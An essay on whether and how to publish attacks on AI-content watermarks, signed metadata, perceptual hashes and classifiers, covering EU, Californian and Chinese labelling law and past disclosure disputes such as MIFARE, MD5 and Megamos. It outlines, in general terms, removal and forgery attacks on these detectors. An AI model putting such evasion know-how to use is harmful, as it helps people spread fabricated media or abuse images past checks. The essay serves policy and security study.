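# Publishing attacks on safety tools that regulators and platforms already rely on

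## The safety tools, who relies on them, and what disclosure means

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese law has required AI services to write a hidden label into the files they generate, and online platforms to check uploads for that label. Taking a screenshot removes the label, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a review of the rules' first ten months.

Anybody can take a screenshot, so no one had to decide whether to disclose that weakness. Other weaknesses take researchers months to find. Whoever finds one in a tool that laws or platforms already depend on has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait before publishing, and how much detail to release. Publishing can push the company behind the tool to repair it and stop regulators from trusting it too much. It can also give a working method to people who want to pass off fabricated pictures as real or keep abuse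 images online.

These tools help people determine, for example, whether an AI system made a piece of content or whether an image is a copy of a known illegal one. There are four main designs. Watermarks and signed metadata mark a file when someone creates it. Perceptual hashes recognise copies of images that a trusted body has put on a list. Classifiers judge content that has no mark and is not on a list. Each tool has an operator, the company or body that runs it and could repair, replace or withdraw it.

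### How the four tools work

A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels of an image, the samples of a sound recording or the word choices of a text. The operator's system uses a secret key to add a faint pattern to the content, which still looks or sounds the same to a person. Later, a detector with the matching key scores a file by how strongly the pattern is present. If the score passes a threshold, the detector reports a watermark.

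In one common design for watermarking text, the key splits the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the AI model leans towards one half. The split looks random to anyone without the key, so a person writing without it lands in the favoured half about 50% of the time. In a passage of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, the square root of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5. A count of 140 is strong evidence of a watermark, because chance would produce such a count less than once in ten million passages. In a passage of 50 tokens, the same 70% share is a count of 35 against an expected 25, which chance produces about once in 300 passages. A platform that checked a million unwatermarked posts of that length at that threshold would wrongly flag about three thousand. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva,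 Bechmann and colleagues), the European Union's guide to marking AI output, exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking on the grounds that it often cannot carry a reliable mark.

Signed metadata sits beside the content instead of inside it. The software that makes or edits a file writes a short statement about the file's origin, such as which program made it and when. It then computes a code from the file that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes, and signs the statement and code together with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature against the signer's public certificate, and the result is a valid signature from a known signer, a broken signature, or no metadata at all. The main industry standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and its public labels are called Content Credentials. A valid signature establishes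 who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement was true.

A perceptual hash is also a short code computed from a file, but similar images get similar codes. The software typically shrinks the image, discards colour and fine detail, and turns the remaining pattern of light and dark into a string of bits. It then compares the string with a list of codes for known images and counts the bits that differ. In a design with 256 bits, two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of them, so an operator might treat a difference of a few dozen as a match. Resized or recompressed copies of known images still match, but new illegal images don't because their codes aren't on the list.

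A classifier is a model that learns from examples to sort content into categories such as abusive or harmless, human-made or AI-made. It outputs a probability, which the operator compares with a threshold. It doesn't need the content to have been marked or listed beforehand, so it is the usual fallback when a mark is missing. It is also the least dependable of the four. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on images made wholly by AI and 55% when AI had edited only part of a genuine picture. Detectors trained on the output of one image model can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer models. A classifier that wrongly flagged only 1% of human work would produce tens of thousands of false accusations a day on Rednote, a Chinese social platform that receives over 9 million posts daily.

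### Removal and forgery

Attacks on any of the four tools are either removal attacks or forgery attacks. A removal attack is a change that stops a tool from recognising content it should. A forgery attack is a change that makes a tool authenticate or flag content it should not.

| Tool | Removal attack | Forgery attack |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Altering or regenerating the content until the detector's score falls below the threshold | Placing the signal in content the operator's system never made, such as a genuine photograph |
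| Signed metadata | Deleting the metadata, or copying the content without it | Obtaining a valid signature on a false statement, through a stolen key or a deceived signer |
| Perceptual hash | Altering a listed image until its code no longer lies near the listed one | Making a harmless image whose code lies near a listed one |
| Classifier | Altering AI-made or abusive content until the model sorts it as human-made or harmless | Altering human-made or harmless content until the model flags it |

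The difficulty varies a good deal from cell to cell. Removing signed metadata takes no skill, while forging it requires getting hold of a key or fooling a device that has one. The consequences differ too. A file whose watermark or signed metadata has been removed looks like the great majority of files online, which never carried a mark, so a careful reader can treat the absence of a mark as no evidence either way. Forgery makes positive results unreliable, and those are the results people act on. Someone who can place an AI company's watermark on a real photograph of a real event can use the detector's positive result to discredit the photograph.

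Hash matching is an exception because removal attacks do more serious harm than forgeries, by letting illegal images circulate again. A forgery can still hurt an innocent person whose harmless picture gets blocked or reported.

### What reliance means, and where the law now requires it

An error in one of these tools matters to the extent that somebody acts on the result. A platform may label an upload "AI-generated" because it found metadata, or delete an upload because a hash matched. A company may also meet a statutory duty by running the tool. In that case, a published attack is evidence about whether the company is complying with the law.

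The European Union has the most detailed scheme. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A provider whose watermark fails under attack therefore hasn't necessarily broken the law. Much depends on whether a sturdier watermark was available at reasonable cost, which a regulator would learn partly from published attacks and defences.

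The practical detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice, whose final text came out on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Bontcheva and her co-chairs hold that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for most content, so they ask signatories to use both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Metadata can carry a detailed, verifiable statement but is easily lost, while a watermark holds little information but is much harder to separate from the content. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, needs only the watermark because plain characters have nowhere to store metadata.

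The Code gives the other two tools a smaller role. Signatories may add perceptual hashing or logs of their output, but neither is sufficient alone. They may also add classifiers that detect AI content without a mark, which Bontcheva and colleagues judged too immature to satisfy Article 50(2) at the time of publication. Signatories must offer a free means of detection and test how well their marks withstand both removal and tampering that misrepresents a file's origin. These obligations conflict somewhat, since an open detector lets an attacker test whether an attack has worked. The Code therefore encourages query rate limits and permits restricted access to detectors for free-form text.

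The legal weight of signing is a little unclear. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says compliance with the Code creates a presumption of compliance with the Act, but the Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In practice, the benefit may be fewer inquiries from regulators, because companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

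Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers with systems on the market before that day had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking and detection duty. Legislators granted this extension in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The marking duty now covers both older and newer systems, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Content generated before 2 August needs no label.

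California's counterpart is the AI Transparency Act, enacted in 2024 as Senate Bill 942. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed it to 2 August 2026. SB 1000 then rewrote much of it with immediate effect on 30 September 2026. Providers must still place a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but the law now applies to any generative system open to the Californian public, not only those with more than a million monthly users. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the hidden disclosure must now be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". The earlier wording mentioned only removal, so the statute now covers forgery as well. The package that the governor signed on 30 September also prohibits deleting a digital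 watermark, as the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced.

From 1 January 2027, California's scheme will also require platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect standard provenance data in the content they distribute, show it to users and refrain from knowingly stripping it. Makers of cameras, phones and recorders will have a similar marking duty for devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028. The European and Californian schemes are close enough that one mark may serve both. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026) reports that the chairs of the European working group on marking describe their rules as aligned with California's. An attack on a widely used watermark would therefore raise compliance questions in both places.

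China's rules are older and rely mainly on metadata. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and distinguish explicit labels, which users can see or hear, from implicit labels in the file's metadata, which name the provider and give the content a reference number. They encourage watermarks but don't require them, according to the English text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025). Platforms must check the metadata of uploads. If it contains no label and the user has declared nothing, they must still label the content as suspected AI output if they detect other traces of generation. Classifiers are used for this last duty, so uncertain results from the weakest tool have legal consequences. Article 10 also forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, fabricate or conceal the labels, or to supply tools for doing so.

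In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to take proportionate measures against illegal content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends specific measures in codes of practice. Its illegal content codes, in force since 17 March 2025, recommend that large services with a medium or high risk of hosting child sexual abuse images use perceptual hash matching to find known images and take them down. They recommend the same for file-sharing services of any size with a high risk. A service may choose a different method but must record how that method meets its duty.

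### The vocabulary of disclosure

Suppose a researcher finds a way to remove the watermark of a widely used image generator. She could publish the whole method immediately, without waiting for the operator to respond, which is called full disclosure. In coordinated disclosure, she would report the method privately to the operator, give it time to respond, and publish after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period between the private report and publication is called the embargo. Without a deadline, an operator can leave the report unanswered indefinitely.

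A proof of concept is a working demonstration, often code, that the attack succeeds. Whether to release one is a separate choice from when to publish. A researcher could wait out a long embargo and then release everything, or publish at once but give only the type of attack, the resources it needs and its measured success rate. Releasing code lets other researchers check the claim and makes it hard for the operator to dismiss. It also lowers the skill an attacker needs, sometimes so far that they only have to run the code.

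Coordinated disclosure requires someone to coordinate with, and for these tools it isn't always obvious who that is. With signed metadata, one body writes the standard, a camera maker or software company holds the signing key, and a website displays the result. Any of them may be responsible for a flaw. When developers release a watermark as open-source code, strangers may run copies that no one can update.

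### Bystanders, and marks that nobody can recall

Attacks on these tools often harm people who never chose the tool and may not know it exists, such as a photographer whose genuine picture is given a forged AI watermark or a child whose abuse image is missed by hash matching. A flaw in ordinary software mostly puts its users at risk, and they can install the update or stop using the program. False results already harm people on Chinese platforms without any attacker. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* reports that digital artists there have had work flagged as possible AI output so often that some livestream themselves drawing to prove otherwise. A published forgery attack would let someone cause false flags deliberately, against a target of their choice.

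Strengthening a watermark is also a less complete repair than a software patch usually is, because every image the operator has already marked still carries the old signal on other people's phones and servers. An embargo can therefore protect future content but does little for content already in circulation. The operator can't simply drop the old scheme either, because under the Code a signatory that replaces a detector must ensure that the new one still reads previously marked content. This helps people check old images, but if attackers have learned to forge the old mark, the new detector will probably accept the forgeries too.

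The operator of a signing system can revoke a compromised certificate, but this also casts doubt on honest files signed with it unless a trusted timestamp shows that they predate the compromise. A platform that matches hashes generally holds only the codes and not the illegal images, so if the hash function changes, the organizations that hold the originals have to recompute the list. Classifiers are the easiest to repair because they don't depend on anything embedded in the file. The operator can retrain the model and run it again on old uploads, but by then the operator may already have taken down an artist's work or let a fabricated video spread.

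## How computer security handles attacks on systems the public depends on

Computer security dealt with attacks on software, smart cards and car locks long before AI images were watermarked, and it has settled on coordinated disclosure with a fixed deadline. This suits software because a company can usually write a patch and send it to users within weeks. Travel cards, car keys and mathematical standards are harder to repair, and disclosing attacks on them has been less predictable.

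### How the deadlines arose

CERT/CC, a coordination centre that Carnegie Mellon University set up with US government money in 1988, was for years the main place to report a software flaw. Its staff passed each report to the company responsible and generally published nothing until a fix existed, which took some companies months or years. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted flaws in full, often with a proof of concept.

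Supporters of full disclosure argue that attackers often know about a flaw already, so secrecy mainly keeps it from users, who could otherwise switch off the affected feature. They also argue that a company loses little from a flaw its customers can't see, and fixes it faster once they can. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued against full disclosure in an October 2001 essay, calling it information anarchy. He pointed to several damaging worms that year, including Code Red and Nimda, which had used flaws that researchers had described in public. But Microsoft had released patches for those flaws before the worms spread, and many administrators hadn't installed them, which weakens his evidence.

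Deadlines are a compromise between these positions. In a message to Bugtraq, CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October it would publish every reported flaw after 45 days, "regardless of the existence or availability of patches". Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still hold back proof-of-concept code. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline but allows earlier or later publication in special circumstances, such as active exploitation or a flaw that can only be fixed by changing an established standard. The exception for standards is relevant to signed metadata, because one company can't change the format alone. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists evidence of active exploitation and an unresponsive vendor among the reasons a flaw may have to be published before the agreed date.

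Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it and at first made almost no exceptions. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix. Microsoft protested, and Google added a 14-day grace period the following month. Attackers could also study the published details while users were still installing the patch, so the team later began to allow 30 more days for installation, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

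Under Google Project Zero's current policy (Google Project Zero, 2019, since updated), if the company releases a fix within 90 days, the report becomes public 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it becomes public on day 90. If the company releases a fix on day 20, for example, the report becomes public on day 50, and if it releases one on day 85, the report becomes public on day 115.

In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began posting a public notice within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). The notice names the company, the product and the date of the 90-day deadline, but gives no technical details. It is meant to alert other companies that build the affected code into their own products, so that they are ready to pass on the fix. The change began as a trial and is still in use. The team's running list, *Reporting Transparency*, includes flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026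 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

### The SDMI music watermarks, 2000 to 2001

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a consortium of about 200 record, electronics and software companies. It wanted music players to detect a hidden watermark in protected songs and block illicit copies. In September 2000 it invited the public to attack six candidate technologies, four of them watermarks, for a prize of up to $10,000. Few people relied on any of them yet, although one, made by Verance, was already in commercial use.

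Contestants had about three weeks. For each watermark, they received one song with and without the mark, and a second song with the mark only. They had to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound, and an online checker reported whether they had succeeded. Edward Felten of Princeton University led a team from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and the checker accepted the team's removal attacks on all four watermarks. The team gave up the prize because claiming it required signing a confidentiality agreement.

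The team did not need to report the attacks privately, since the consortium had asked for them. The conflict began when the team prepared to present its paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. Matthew Oppenheim, an official of the Recording Industry Association of America, wrote to Felten on SDMI's behalf, warning that publication could expose the team to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 US law against bypassing copy protection. He pointed out that the Verance watermark was already on the market. The team withdrew the paper on 26 April, but somebody had already put a draft on the web.

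In June the team, represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that it could publish. The RIAA and SDMI replied that they did not intend to sue, and the team presented the paper in August 2001 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading academic conference. In November the judge dismissed the case because he saw no live dispute. The letter had delayed formal publication by about four months, and no court had ruled on whether the law supported the letter's claims.

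SDMI never adopted a technology to screen out illicit copies in the second phase of its players. In May 2001 it announced that its members couldn't agree on any of the candidates, then went dormant. Its members had conflicting commercial interests from the start, so the attacks were probably only one cause of the failure. Still, the consortium learned that its watermarks were weak before millions of players depended on them.

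### The MIFARE Classic transit card, 2008

MIFARE Classic was a contactless chip made by the Dutch semiconductor company NXP. London's Oyster card, Boston's CharlieCard and the new Dutch national travel card all used it, as did the entry badges of many offices, including Dutch government buildings. NXP had kept the chip's encryption method secret. Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz presented a partial reconstruction of it in December 2007, and a group led by Bart Jacobs at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out the rest by March 2008. After one or two exchanges with a genuine card reader, the Nijmegen group could recover a card's secret key in less than a second of computing on ordinary hardware and then clone the card.

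The university told the Dutch government and NXP about the weakness in early March, shortly before announcing it in general terms. The group withheld the full method until a conference in October and did not release software with the paper. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid publication.

On 18 July 2008 the court refused to block the article. It held that freedom of expression protects scientific publication, and that NXP had not offered a strong enough justification for restricting it. The public had an interest in knowing about a serious flaw in a chip that protected buildings and fares. The judge also concluded that any damage to NXP would come from its having made and sold a defective chip, not from the article describing the defect.

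The operators used the seven months unevenly. The Dutch government tightened security at its buildings, and NXP offered a stronger chip that could work with existing readers. London was issuing Oyster cards with a different chip by 2010, while the Dutch travel card took longer to change. Programmers outside the group shared their own implementations of the attack soon after the paper appeared. Cards already in use stayed vulnerable until they expired, but the transport companies could find and block many altered cards using their central records of journeys and payments.

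### The forged certificate authority, 2008

Anyone who visits a secure website relies on a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the site's identity with a digital signature. The authority signs a short code computed from the certificate. If someone can make two certificates with the same code, the signature on one is also valid on the other. MD5, an old method for computing these codes, had this weakness. Chinese researchers published the first pairs of files with the same MD5 code in 2004, but several authorities kept using MD5.

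Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and five colleagues showed that the weakness could be exploited in practice. In a sample of 30,000 website certificates they found about 9,000 signed with MD5, and RapidSSL, a brand of the American company VeriSign, had issued 97% of those. They used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles and spent less than $700 on certificates to obtain a forged authority certificate that every major browser accepted, and its holder could have impersonated any secure website.

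The team announced its forged certificate in Berlin on 30 December 2008. It had already told browser makers, including Microsoft and Mozilla, under confidentiality agreements. It didn't tell VeriSign, because it feared that a certificate company would go to court to stop the talk. The team had set the certificate to expire in 2004 to limit what a thief could do with it, and it kept the private key secret. For several months it withheld the details of its improved method for making certificates collide.

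VeriSign moved RapidSSL off MD5 on the day of the talk, and nobody went to court. The fix was quick because the attack required a new MD5 signature from a certificate authority. Once RapidSSL stopped making these signatures, nobody could forge more certificates, and the legitimate ones it had already issued remained safe. Image watermarks can't be fixed this way, because an attacker can study the marks already in circulation.

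Some other users of MD5 kept using it. In 2012 researchers discovered that Flame, a piece of spying software, had used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as a Microsoft update, because one of Microsoft's licensing systems still signed with MD5. Stevens analysed the forged certificate and found an unpublished variant of the collision method. Flame's makers evidently had expertise of their own, which supports the old argument that capable attackers don't depend on academic papers. The case also shows that even a spectacular demonstration can have limited effect when many separate organisations have to act on it.

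### The Megamos car immobiliser, 2012 to 2015

Megamos Crypto was the encryption in a chip inside car keys, and the car's immobiliser let the engine start only if it recognised the chip. Volkswagen, Audi, Porsche and many other makes used it, so millions of drivers depended on it. Roel Verdult and Baris Ege of Radboud University and Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham found several ways to recover the chip's secret key. Where the carmaker had chosen weak secret keys, the search took only minutes on a laptop.

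Flavio Garcia, Roel Verdult and Baris Ege found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip used in car immobilisers. They told its manufacturer in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present their paper at the USENIX symposium in August 2013. Volkswagen, which used the chip, learned of the paper only in May 2013 and asked the High Court in London for an injunction to stop publication. In June, Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary one pending a trial.

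Birss's reasoning depended largely on where the researchers had got the algorithm. They had extracted it from a locksmith's programming tool that a Bulgarian company had sold online since about 2009. Birss thought it likely that the tool's makers had obtained the algorithm through a breach of confidence, and that the researchers hadn't cared enough about its origin. He accepted that the researchers were responsible academics doing legitimate work and that academic free speech had great value, but he weighed this against the risk of helping car thieves. Volkswagen had proposed that the researchers publish without the algorithm. They declined because other researchers could not have checked the result without it.

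The case settled before a full trial, and the paper appeared at USENIX in August 2015 with one sentence removed. The two-year delay did little to protect cars already on the road, because repairing them required new key chips and new hardware in each vehicle. It did give manufacturers more time to choose something else for new models. Meanwhile, anyone could still buy a tool containing the algorithm, and a thief who bought it could learn more about the weakness than drivers knew.

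The Dutch and English rulings dealt with different facts, so the common contrast between a liberal Dutch court and a restrictive English one is only partly fair. The Nijmegen group had worked out the MIFARE cipher by lawfully studying cards and readers, while the English case was about confidential information. A researcher who attacks a watermark using only the images a company publishes is closer to the Dutch case than one who works from leaked detector code.

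### Three cryptographic disclosures in 2026

HAWK was a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, and a candidate in a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Nobody relied on it, because NIST had not yet chosen it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

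Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the method and demonstration code, and posted to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. It withheld essentially nothing about the attack. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to a dated timeline in Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), and NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page now lists it as withdrawn. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK could still be secure with other settings but would then be too inefficient to compete.

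Even this embargo had drawbacks. On 25 June another group of cryptographers proposed a different and more drastic attack on HAWK. Saarinen spent about two days testing it with AI models and showed on 5 July that one of its assumptions failed. By then HAWK's designers may have known of the attack that would end their candidacy, while outsiders were still arguing over one that didn't work. There was also a risk that somebody else would find the working attack before it was published. Leiden University reports that two Dutch researchers had been one modest step away from it, and that a human reached similar results later the same week.

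In November Anthropic disclosed a set of results about lattices, the regular grids of points that underlie NIST's new quantum-resistant standards. Companies were already adopting those standards. The main result was a quantum attack on some structured lattice problems. Anthropic gave the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, and they published their verdict as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 30 November, the day Anthropic released the papers.

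CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack did not come close to breaking the standards. The attack has an advantage only when the systems are scaled up in a particular way. Against the smallest versions in use, the panel estimated that it would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need far fewer, though still too many to be practical. The panel nonetheless expected the attack to improve. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, to choose the highest security level they could support, and to design systems so that they could replace a cryptographic method quickly.

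The two weeks between notice and publication were too short for anyone to replace a standard. But they gave independent experts time to work out how serious the result was, so readers saw the attack and an informed judgement of it on the same day. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the announcement still drew a backlash from security specialists who thought it alarming.

The third disclosure concerned cryptography already in use. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting this cryptography. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods immediately. The Korea Herald used the agency's more worrying phrase in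 its headline, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies endorsed the faster switch, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, but almost every detail stayed secret. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels.

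On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and they gave no date for publishing the findings. Both now plan to replace their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

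Discussion soon centred on the missing details. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, described specialists trying to reassure businesses while advising them to move quickly. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argued that everyone else had to guess because the people who knew the facts were sworn to secrecy. Soghoian also argued that panic could push organisations into a rushed migration that takes important systems offline.

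Some of the guesses were specific. In its guidance, the NSA listed methods to remove but did not say that anyone had broken them. According to Soghoian, the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from that list that the secret finding might be an attack by ordinary computers on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, which underlie many digital signatures. The security writer Bruce Schneier said that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense, which may mean no more than that an attack is faster than it should be. Neither claim has been confirmed. The episode shows how hard it is to warn operators without also telling attackers where to look.

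### What decided the outcomes

| Case | In public use when found? | What a repair required | Private notice | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDMI, 2000 | One watermark of the four | Choosing another technology | The consortium invited attacks | Dismissed the case without deciding the legal question |
| MIFARE Classic, 2008 | Yes, in transit and buildings | New cards and some new readers | About 7 months | Allowed publication |
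| MD5, 2008 | Yes, across the web | A change at each certificate authority | Browser makers only | None |
| Megamos, 2012 | Yes, in millions of cars | New hardware in keys and cars | 9 months for the chip maker | Blocked publication, which followed after 2 years |
| HAWK, 2026 | No | Withdrawing or redesigning the candidate | 4 to 8 weeks | None |
| Lattice results, 2026 | Yes, but the attack is impractical | None yet | 2 weeks | None |
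| Unpublished findings, 2026 | Yes, across the internet | Replacing cryptography worldwide | No publication date | None |

An embargo protects people only if the operator can use the time, which depends mostly on whether it controls the broken part. The length of the notice explains surprisingly little about the outcome. VeriSign had no notice, but it controlled its own signing system and ended the danger to its customers in a day. The Megamos chip's maker had nine months and the court added two years, yet affected cars still couldn't be repaired cheaply at the end, because Volkswagen would have had to reach every car.

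HAWK was the easiest case because the attack came before deployment. Its designers lost years of work, but no user had anything to replace, so Anthropic could publish even the demonstration code without putting anyone at risk. SDMI had much the same opportunity but tried to suppress what its own contest had revealed. A company or standards body that invites attacks on a new watermark before platforms adopt it, and lets the attackers publish, learns about flaws when they do the least damage.

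Courts affected when the attacks were published more than whether they were. All four older attacks eventually appeared in print, and only one judge blocked a paper. Fear of being sued probably did as much harm as any ruling, because it led the MD5 team to hide its work from the company best placed to fix the problem. Coordinated disclosure depends on researchers trusting that a private report won't bring a lawsuit, and conferences and companies have since written rules to encourage that trust.

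The unpublished findings are the hardest to judge because outsiders can't see how severe they are. Withholding the method seems right while much of the internet still uses the affected cryptography. The companies' timetable suggests that even well-resourced organisations need months, so a 45-day or 90-day limit would expire long before most operators had replaced the cryptography. CERT/CC's exception for changes to established standards is meant for this sort of flaw. Not naming the algorithm or giving a date is harder to defend. Operators need to know what to replace first, and without a deadline nobody outside the small informed group can tell whether the secrecy has gone on too long. However, naming the algorithm could direct rival laboratories to the same discovery, which two companies have already made separately.

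Upgrading quickly also can't protect messages that adversaries have already intercepted. The NSA warned that they are already storing encrypted messages to decrypt later.

The secret findings may also affect provenance tools. C2PA, the standard for signed metadata, lets signers use P-256. If Schneier's source is right and the attack becomes practical, an attacker could forge a signer's signature without stealing the key. Switching to a new signature algorithm would protect new files, but the trusted timestamps used to verify old ones also rely on ordinary digital signatures.

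## When publishing helps: the arguments, a simple model and the dispute over Glaze

One company ended most of the danger from the MD5 attack in a day, while carmakers had no cheap way to repair the Megamos chip. Since the early 2000s, scholars have tried to use differences like this to explain in general when publishing a flaw does more good than harm. Most started from ordinary software, which can usually be patched, and their conclusions can reverse when a tool's flaws cannot be fully repaired. The best-documented dispute over such a flaw concerns Glaze, a program that artists use to hinder AI imitation of their work.

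### What attackers and defenders each learn

Computer security has a slogan, "no security through obscurity", which means that hiding how a system works won't keep it safe for long. Soldiers learn the opposite, that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire tried to explain how both could be right. He rates a disclosure by how much it helps attackers, who may learn of a weakness they would have missed, and by how much it helps defenders, who may learn of a fix or hear about the problem for the first time.

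| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source | Public domain |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing | Military |

The position of a minefield belongs in the military cell, because disclosing it gives the enemy a safe route and teaches the army nothing. A new encryption method belongs in the open-source cell, because outside experts may find mistakes in it before anyone relies on it. In the information-sharing cell, disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot, so it matters a great deal who receives the information. A published attack on a working watermark usually starts in this cell, and coordinated disclosure is meant to inform defenders first.

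Swire argues that computers differ from minefields because attackers can easily try again. A hidden defence works best against someone who has never encountered it. Anyone can buy a copy of a mass-market program and probe it thousands of times at home, so its defences don't stay hidden for long. Attackers can probe a watermark in much the same way if its detector is public.

The open-source view depends on three assumptions: disclosure gives attackers little help, it improves the design of defences, and it spreads those defences to others who need them. Swire thought secrecy was useful more often than open-source advocates admitted, because one or more of these assumptions can fail in practice. For watermarks, the third is the weakest, since a better scheme does not protect pictures that already carry the old mark.

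Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, brought the same debate to AI. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's job harder, but object to relying on it, because operators become overconfident and nobody outside finds the mistakes. They also defend attack papers, arguing that the weakness exists whether or not anyone writes about it and that other designers can learn from a paper what to avoid. However, they say that a good attack paper should offer some insight or mitigation beyond the attack itself, and that security researchers generally favour disclosure in stages over immediate full disclosure.

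Hall and colleagues start from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. In modern practice this means publishing the method and keeping only the key secret. The principle is also a useful test for watermarks. Publishing a watermark's design does little harm if the watermark survives attackers who know the design but not the key. If it doesn't survive them, the operator has been depending on a secret that a leak or a patient researcher could expose. Hall and colleagues are mainly concerned with openness about AI systems in general, so their argument supports publication but doesn't settle how long a researcher should wait.

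### Whether finding flaws pays at all

Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, doubted that the effort people put into finding software flaws was worthwhile. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, imagined a researcher who is the first person anywhere to find a flaw in a popular program. If she reports it, the company releases a patch and a description together, and attackers go after everyone who is slow to install the patch. Call the harm from that public phase *P*. If she keeps quiet, perhaps nobody ever finds the flaw again and there is no harm at all. But a criminal may find it with probability *r*, exploit it in secret and cause harm *S*, until someone notices and the public phase follows anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

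*r* × (*S* + *P*) > *P*

This condition is hard to meet. If secret exploitation does a tenth as much harm as the public phase, *r* has to exceed 1/1.1, or about 91%. Rescorla assumed that criminals make every rediscovery. This assumption favours disclosure, because an honest second finder would not exploit the flaw in secret.

To estimate *r*, he used a public database of software flaws. If researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws, the rate of new finds in any one release should fall as it aged, and each remaining flaw would be fairly likely to be rediscovered. He found only weak signs of such a decline. On the reading most favourable to disclosure, the supply had a half-life of about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no decline at all. If the supply is endless, the chance that anyone rediscovers a particular flaw is close to zero, and disclosure only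 causes attacks that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

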